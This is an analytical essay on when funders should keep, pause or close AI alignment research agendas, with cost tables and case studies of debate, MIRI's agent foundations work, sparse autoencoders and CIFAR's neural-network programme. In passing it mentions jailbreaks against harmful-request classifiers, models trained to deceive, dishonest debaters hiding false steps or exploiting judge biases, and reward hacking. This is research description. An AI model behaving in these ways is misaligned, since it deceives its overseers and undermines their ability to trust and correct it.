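Organisations may respond to good news better than to bad. Kogut (1991), in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, studied 92 manufacturing joint ventures, in which two or more firms share a business. Unexpected growth in the product's market made one partner more likely to buy the venture, but unexpected shortfalls did not affect the chance that the partners would dissolve it. Kogut took this as strong evidence that firms hold joint ventures as options to expand. The finding is only mildly reassuring for a safety team, because evidence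 for reopening an alignment agenda may be neither public nor profitable, unlike a growing market.

Some investors do stop on time. Guler found in her thesis, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, that venture capital firms were equally good at managing successful investments but differed greatly in their ability to end failing ones. Firms with more experience and less spare money were better at it, and this ability predicted their long-run performance. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms that dropped products during development ran more projects, and more varied ones, than other firms, and tended to employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward efficient abandonment. A funder with several agendas can see what else the money would buy, which probably makes closure easier.

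Starting small does not seem to help unless the organisation also moves its resources. *Real Options Logic Revisited* measured both practices in product development. Neither had a significant effect on new product sales by itself, but firms that did both, or neither, performed better than firms that did only one. A funder that starts skeleton teams and never moves the money would be in the group that performed worse.

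But some late closures are reasonable. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation", in which sunk costs make it sensible to continue a project that was not worth starting. Suppose a programme costs $18 million and has an expected value of $15 million, so the funder declines it. If a skeleton team then completes $4 million of the work, the programme is worth finishing, because the remaining $14 million is less than the expected value. Each decision is correct when the funder makes it, yet the funder ends up paying $18 million for something worth $15 million. It can avoid this only by counting the likely cost of continuing before it agrees to the skeleton team.

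### Whether the arrival of advanced AI supplies an expiry date

An AI safety agenda does expire, at the deadline. Adner and Levinthal anticipated this kind of expiry when they noted that a rival can end an option by entering the market first. They added that nobody can specify the date in advance, and that the firm may still be able to use the technology in another market. A safety team could similarly argue that its work would remain useful for later AI systems.

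An unknown deadline also leaves the funder with no clear point at which to stop funding the team. If the hazard is constant, the expected wait never gets shorter, so the case for keeping the team is as good at the fifth annual review as at the first. If the hazard rises, closure eventually becomes the best choice. In the worked comparison, this happens when the mean wait falls below about 20 months, if the calculation includes the reopened programme's salaries. A funder could use that threshold to decide when to close the team, but it would have to name the forecast it will use. Otherwise, because published forecasts are decades apart, the team's supporters can always find one that leaves enough time.

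A near deadline limits the damage from never closing a team, because salaries stop when it arrives. Suppose the funder reopens the agenda promptly after favourable evidence but ignores all unfavourable evidence. With the inputs of the worked comparison and a hazard of 0.1, the skeleton team is worth $5.4 million less than closure. At a hazard of 0.35, it is worth $0.8 million more than closure, but less than dormancy.

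### Whether safety research is easier to stop than to start

The option-value argument for continuing safety research of doubtful worth assumes that a programme is easier to stop than to start. One commenter disputed this because people come to depend on the work for a living. The commenter added that stopping is even harder when impartial outsiders find the work difficult to evaluate, as they would with most theoretical alignment research.

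The evidence partly supports both positions. The submarine study suggests that rebuilding a research team is slow, which makes starting hard. But the records of venture capital firms and drug companies suggest that stopping is hard too.

Philanthropic funders may also struggle to close teams, even though letting a grant lapse appears easier than dismissing employees. Venture capital, like a grant, ends unless somebody agrees to continue it, and Guler's investors kept agreeing, perhaps partly because of personal ties. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* tracked 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies to compare domestic with foreign investors, whose emotional and social ties to a company may differ. Domestic investors had a strong tendency to keep funding unsuccessful companies. AI safety is a small field in which many grantmakers know the researchers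 they fund, so they may behave more like the domestic investors.

### Teams that survive but never grow

A skeleton team can also stay small after the evidence has come to favour expanding it. Its best members may have left by then, since the researchers with the best outside offers have the most reason to leave a team with no prospect of growing. Losing them makes expansion slower and less likely. In the worked comparison at a hazard of 0.1, the team has almost no advantage over closure if departures cut its two-year head start to one year.

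The remaining members may be the only people who can judge the agenda, and everyone knows they want it to continue. The positive result in the earlier example raised the probability that the agenda was needed from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose instead that the members report success 80 percent of the time if the agenda is needed and 60 percent of the time if it is not. A report of success then raises the probability only to 25 percent. Reopening from a skeleton team would lose $6 million on average, so a sensible funder would ignore the report even when it was right.

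Other funders may also judge the team's work by its size. Mohammadi (2014) examined 5,016 rounds of venture capital in 1,728 companies and found that when an early investor stopped investing, the company's next round was smaller and its new investors were of lower quality. Mohammadi interprets the withdrawal as a negative signal, although later investors may also have seen the same faults. A cut from twelve researchers to three is less drastic than a complete withdrawal, but outsiders who know nothing else about the agenda could draw the same conclusion, so a funder who cuts back an agenda because it is premature should say so publicly.

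### What each failure costs

A funder that closes a team late pays the carrying cost for longer. Missed reopenings lower p, the chance that decisive evidence leads to reopening. The table applies both failures to the worked comparison at a hazard of 0.1. It assumes that the funder would miss reopenings equally often after closure and that, except where noted, a missed reopening ends the team.

| What the funder does | Skeleton team, over closure ($ million) | Dormant agenda, over closure ($ million) |
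|---|---|---|
| Acts promptly on all evidence | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Closes one year late | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Closes two years late | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Never closes after bad news | −5.36 | 0.51 |
| Misses one in five justified reopenings | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Misses half of justified reopenings | −0.18 | 0.50 |
| Never closes or reopens | −10.00 | −1.00 |

A delay of less than three months in closing is enough to make dormancy a better choice than a skeleton team. A delay of about 26 months removes the skeleton team's advantage over closure, and 17 months is enough if the team's research is worthless after the bad news. Dormancy remains worthwhile even if the funder never closes anything, because maintaining records costs so little.

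Missed reopenings do more harm when keeping the team small causes them. Suppose outsiders dismiss a shrunken team but would consider a new proposal for a closed agenda on its merits. The skeleton team then loses its advantage over closure if the funder misses about one justified reopening in ten, or one in eight after deducting the reopened programme's $18 million in salaries.

#### Fixed terms

A funder can set the missing expiry date by agreeing at the start to close the team after a fixed number of years unless the funder has reopened the agenda by then. The deadline helps a funder who would otherwise ignore bad news, but a funder who responds promptly to news loses the chance to act on evidence that arrives after the deadline.

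| Length of term | Value over closure if the funder acts promptly ($ million) | Value over closure if the funder ignores bad news until the term ends ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 years | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 3 years | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| 5 years | 1.24 | −0.64 |
| No term | 1.31 | −5.36 |

A two-year term costs a prompt funder $0.4 million and saves a slow one almost $6 million. Few funders can be sure which they are, so a short term is cheap insurance. It works only if the funder refuses to renew the team on the same case, since venture capital firms already have renewable terms.

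Reviews on fixed dates are a weaker version of the same commitment. Keeping the team is worth about $0.76 million more than closure if the funder actually makes a decision at each yearly review, but $0.10 million more if the funder closes the team two years late.

#### Outside judges and written conditions

An outside judge who closes a failed team one year sooner adds about $0.6 million. Such a judge understands the work less well than the team's members do, but is worth having even if they miss up to a fifth of the justified reopenings. The judge should have no personal ties to the team and should see its raw results as well as its account of them.

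Writing reopening conditions in advance reduces missed reopenings. If this raises the share of justified reopenings that happen from 60 to 90 percent, the skeleton team's value over closure rises from $0.12 million to $1.01 million. Somebody also needs the authority to act when the agenda meets a condition. The American energy research agency ARPA-E gives its staff this kind of authority. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reports that they can end a funded project or increase or reduce its budget and timeline, whereas staff at most public funders rarely intervene. *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, in Physics Today, says a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

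The objection that fixed criteria don't account for later learning also applies to reopening conditions, because a discovery that nobody listed may justify reopening. The funder should therefore have to consider reopening when the agenda meets the conditions, but remain free to reopen for other reasons.

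## Alignment agendas that were cut back and what happened next

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, stopped supporting the agent foundations agenda in 2024. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders. Neither organisation announced a review date or a measurable condition for reopening the work. Debate, an agenda from 2018, had few researchers for years before the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, expanded it in 2025.

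### Debate

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. This is meant to let people supervise systems whose work is too complicated for them to check directly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) supports the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can check a proposed solution, such as a completed timetable, to any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge can check.

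"AI Safety via Debate" reported a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two debaters tried to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The experiment did not test whether people could follow a real argument.

No organisation seems to have announced that it was cutting back work on debate. Debate's best-known weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with so many steps that even an honest opponent cannot find the false one. Rosa Del Mar (2026), summarising an interview with Irving, describes a similar problem in experiments with human debaters, who learned to win by moving the discussion to points that confused the judge. That may be why interest in debate fell, but a second-hand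 summary is weak evidence.

Research continued on a small scale. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the conditions under which debate rewards honesty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented a version in which the honest debater has the advantage even with limited computing time. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) had language models debate before a judge that could either ask for more argument or vote. Nobody seems to have paid these researchers to wait for a revival. Their employers probably covered the work from broader research budgets, and there is no public figure for its cost.

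#### Expansion at UK AISI

UK AISI formed an alignment team and published its research agenda in May 2025. The team initially focused on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, according to UK AISI's introduction to its debate sequence. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlined how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, led the team's research, according to a UK AISI job advertisement.

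*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* followed in June 2025 with a new method, in which one AI breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described UK AISI's alignment team as new and credited the method to work led by Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind. The method came out a month after the agenda, so most of the work must have started earlier.

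Funding arrived within a year. In the summer of 2025, UK AISI announced a grant programme called the Alignment Project. By 20 February 2026 it had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. They cover fields from cryptography to cognitive science, so only part of the money can have gone to debate.

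Experienced people probably shortened this restart. UK AISI could hire one of the inventors of debate and use a method that a Google DeepMind researcher had led work on. Other employers had paid to keep both people available, so UK AISI had not had to. A funder whose former researchers are likely to stay in the field can also rely on other employers to keep them available, and save the carrying cost of a skeleton team.

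Irving may have influenced which agenda was chosen more than how fast the work went. A new team under another leader might have started with a different approach to scalable oversight. The person who remembers an agenda best is also likely to favour it, so the revival is weaker evidence of debate's merit than if people new to it had chosen it.

Some later work seems to have needed only the published research. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a February 2026 forum post by Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako, who appear to be newcomers, on debates about coding and reasoning tasks. Anyone with access to language models can now run such an experiment, which was not true in 2018.

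#### Debate in late 2026

Research on debate is active again, with mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in another AI's scoring. It left for future work the tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where debate would be most useful. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, especially those with low confidence. With weaker language models as judges, the effect on accuracy ranged from significant improvement to decline. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI reported at the London Alignment Workshop 2026 that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

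The theory has also advanced. The June 2025 method guarantees good results only on average across questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method with worst-case guarantees, though it handles the same class of problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus more on what an AI can learn from debates, since showing that a judge could settle a question does not show how to train a model to answer it.

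By August 2026 Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment organisation he had co-founded, according to 80,000 Hours. If UK AISI's work on debate continues at the same speed without him, that would suggest his presence mattered mainly at the start.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. Its researchers hope that a better theory would show how to build a very capable AI that keeps its intended goals.

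MIRI dates its focus on this research to 2013, and ended its support because it expected advanced AI too soon. Stewart (2024) wrote in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. According to *May 2024 Newsletter* (MIRI, 2024), the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of MIRI's team expected.

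MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered refocusing the team or sponsoring it as an independent group with restricted funding. That group could have served as a skeleton team at little cost to MIRI if outside donors had paid for it. MIRI concluded that parting ways made the most sense but did not give detailed reasons.

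MIRI could have paid for a skeleton team itself, but its reserves would have fallen below its own minimum. At the end of 2024, it had $16 million in reserves, which it expected to last just over two years, and its policy was to hold at least two years' worth. With three more researchers at $0.5 million each per year, the cost assumed in the earlier examples, the reserves would have lasted about 20 months. MIRI also did not know whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would support its new work on policy and communications.

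Closing the team took up research time before anyone had left. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He said that taking part in MIRI's decision, and later looking for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. The earlier comparisons between a skeleton team and closure leave out this lost time.

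A long pause in AI development would be the strongest reason for MIRI to reopen its agent foundations agenda. MIRI is campaigning for such a pause, and if it succeeds, its reason for dropping the agenda will disappear. It could prepare with little effort by writing down this condition for reopening, checking that the team's unfinished work is stored somewhere, and contacting former members once a year. The agenda would then be dormant instead of closed, which suits work that is too slow for present timelines.

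As of late 2026, MIRI does not appear to have reopened the team, and it is unclear how much of the work its former members have been able to continue. Without a restart, there is no direct evidence of whether their involvement would speed one up. Their knowledge probably matters more than it would for debate, because an unfinished theory may depend on ideas that only a few people understand, while newcomers can test a debate method on existing language models.

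### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to a concept people can recognise, so that they can read what the model is representing.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. Some test requests used types of jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe trained directly on the model's activity.

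The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit its training data. One using about 20 latents could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team found this disheartening, but not enough on its own to change direction. It changed direction because other projects had also found SAEs disappointing, including for removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared SAEs with simpler classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found that SAEs had no consistent advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative"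 than those the group had posted a few months earlier.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both sets of results, so a funder should not count them as two independent pieces of bad news.

#### Keeping the people and changing their work

Google DeepMind moved the researchers to neighbouring problems, so it did not need a skeleton team. They began comparing different models' internal workings, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason before answering. They still used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as one of their tools, and had already published a collection of trained SAEs called Gemma Scope. Keeping the option to resume SAE research therefore probably cost almost nothing extra. A large organisation can reassign researchers more easily than a foundation that funds separate groups, although the researchers may still lose some skill with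 a method they seldom use.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs. They could imagine returning if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. These conditions are reasonable but vague, so supporters and critics could easily disagree about whether they had been met.

The team's own experiment could provide a clearer trigger, since Smith and colleagues noted that a task SAEs failed could be used to measure later progress. The harmful-request test is not ideal because the linear probe already does almost perfectly, so an SAE could do little better than match it. A better condition would be success on a task where linear probes fail, such as finding a problem that nobody knew to look for. SAEs had already shown some promise here by revealing accidental formatting differences between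 the harmful and harmless examples in the team's data.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* among Google DeepMind's work, which suggests the team kept to its new direction that year. Other groups continued to study SAEs. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a return to fundamental SAE research by late 2026. If it did return, it could draw on both its own experienced staff and several years of other groups' publications, so it would be hard to tell which had sped up the restart.

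The earlier history of SAEs is the closest of these cases to a revival without a surviving team. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2021 that had already applied it to language models. Interpretability teams later used it on a much larger scale. No funder seems to have kept the earlier groups together for that purpose, and a published method with working code was probably enough for the later teams to build on. This is only a partial example, because nobody had closed the earlier work.

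### Neural networks in Canada

Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, are the basis of today's advanced AI, but in 2004 most academic researchers had little interest in them. That year Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to fund a small programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

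CIFAR's programme cost it half a million dollars a year, according to *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014), although other press coverage suggests about twice that. It brought computer scientists, biologists, physicists and psychologists together for regular workshops. The budget was too small to pay all their salaries, and many of them already had university posts. The full cost of sustaining the field was therefore much higher than CIFAR's share.

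Some of the capacity also existed before the programme. CIFAR had supported Hinton since 1987. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Toronto Life that about ten students worked in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, when jobs and funding were scarce.

The programme then trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, and Sandusky counts more than 2,700 alumni over the following two decades. *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Hinton's students built a speech-recognition system in 2009 that outperformed the products of three decades of corporate research. Andrew Ng, a member of the programme, founded a deep learning project at Google in 2011.

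By 2017 the amounts of money were far larger. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, opened with pledges of $50 million from the province, up to $40 million from the federal government and $80 million over ten years from companies, as Canadian Healthcare Technology reported in *Vector aims to build an AI supercluster* (2017). CIFAR renewed its own programme in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to its *Learning in Machines & Brains*. Each renewal decision gave CIFAR a chance to stop funding the programme, and a funder of a skeleton team would also need such chances.

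Companies could read the research on the speech-recognition method, but those that adopted it early had help from somebody who had worked on it, which suggests that people mattered. Microsoft and IBM took two of Hinton's students as interns. Hinton offered to send a third, Navdeep Jaitly, to the maker of the BlackBerry phone for a summer to show its staff how to use the method. The company declined, so Jaitly went to Google, which built the technology into its Android system.

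However, faster computers did much to make neural networks practical, and other researchers could have used them too. The main training method had been public since the 1980s. Members of the programme said in 2014 that the deep learning revolution was inevitable, but that their work and Hinton's leadership brought products such as speech recognition sooner. This is plausible, but they were judging their own work, and nobody seems to have measured how much time they saved.

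### Why remembered successes overstate the value of small teams

CIFAR's programme is famous because neural networks succeeded. Sandusky's account, for example, appeared on CIFAR's website the day Hinton won the Nobel Prize. If neural networks had failed, few people would now know CIFAR had spent half a million dollars a year on them, and nobody would cite the programme as a reason for keeping small teams.

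Suppose funders keep 100 small teams for ten years, and ten of their agendas revive. People then write histories of nine of the ten that revived, but only nine of the 90 that did not.

| Group of teams | Agenda revived | Agenda did not revive | Share revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 teams | 10 | 90 | 10 percent |
| Teams with a written history | 9 | 9 | 50 percent |

The histories are biased enough to change a funder's decision. A funder who read all of them would put the chance of a revival at 50 percent instead of 10 percent. In the worked comparison at a hazard of 0.1, if the chance that evidence favours reopening is 50 percent, a skeleton team is worth $5.8 million more than closure and a dormant agenda is worth $3.2 million more. If the chance is 10 percent, a skeleton team is worth $0.2 million less than closure, and dormancy is the best choice.

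Surviving teams also tend to get credit for the whole revival in the histories, but a skeleton team is valuable only if it makes the restart faster or cheaper. Suppose surviving teams helped in this way in four of the ten revivals, while publications and newcomers would have revived the work just as quickly in the other six. At $0.5 million a year each, the 100 teams cost $500 million over ten years. That is $125 million for each restart they improved, compared with the $5 million that would appear in the history of a single successful team.

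Revivals by newcomers are easier to overlook because a graduate student who finds an old paper and improves on it makes a less memorable story than someone who stays with an unpopular idea for twenty years and is proved right. The well-known examples therefore understate how often research is revived without a skeleton team.

Failures are hard to identify even when they are public. Of these cases, MIRI's agent foundations work comes closest to a small effort that never succeeded, because MIRI supported it for about eleven years and then stopped expecting results in time. But it was MIRI's main focus for part of that period, not the remnant of a larger programme, and its results could still prove useful. The case is well documented only because MIRI is well known and announced its decision. If two little-known researchers had lost their grant in the same year, there might be no public record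 that their agenda had ended.

A fairer estimate would start from a list of agendas made before their outcomes were known. The *Shallow Reviews* of 2024 and 2025 could provide this list, since they describe many agendas whether or not the work later succeeds. In a few years, a funder could check which agendas shrank, which grew again, and whether former members or newcomers did the work. The funder could also ask the people who restarted an agenda what they needed from former members that they could not find in publications.
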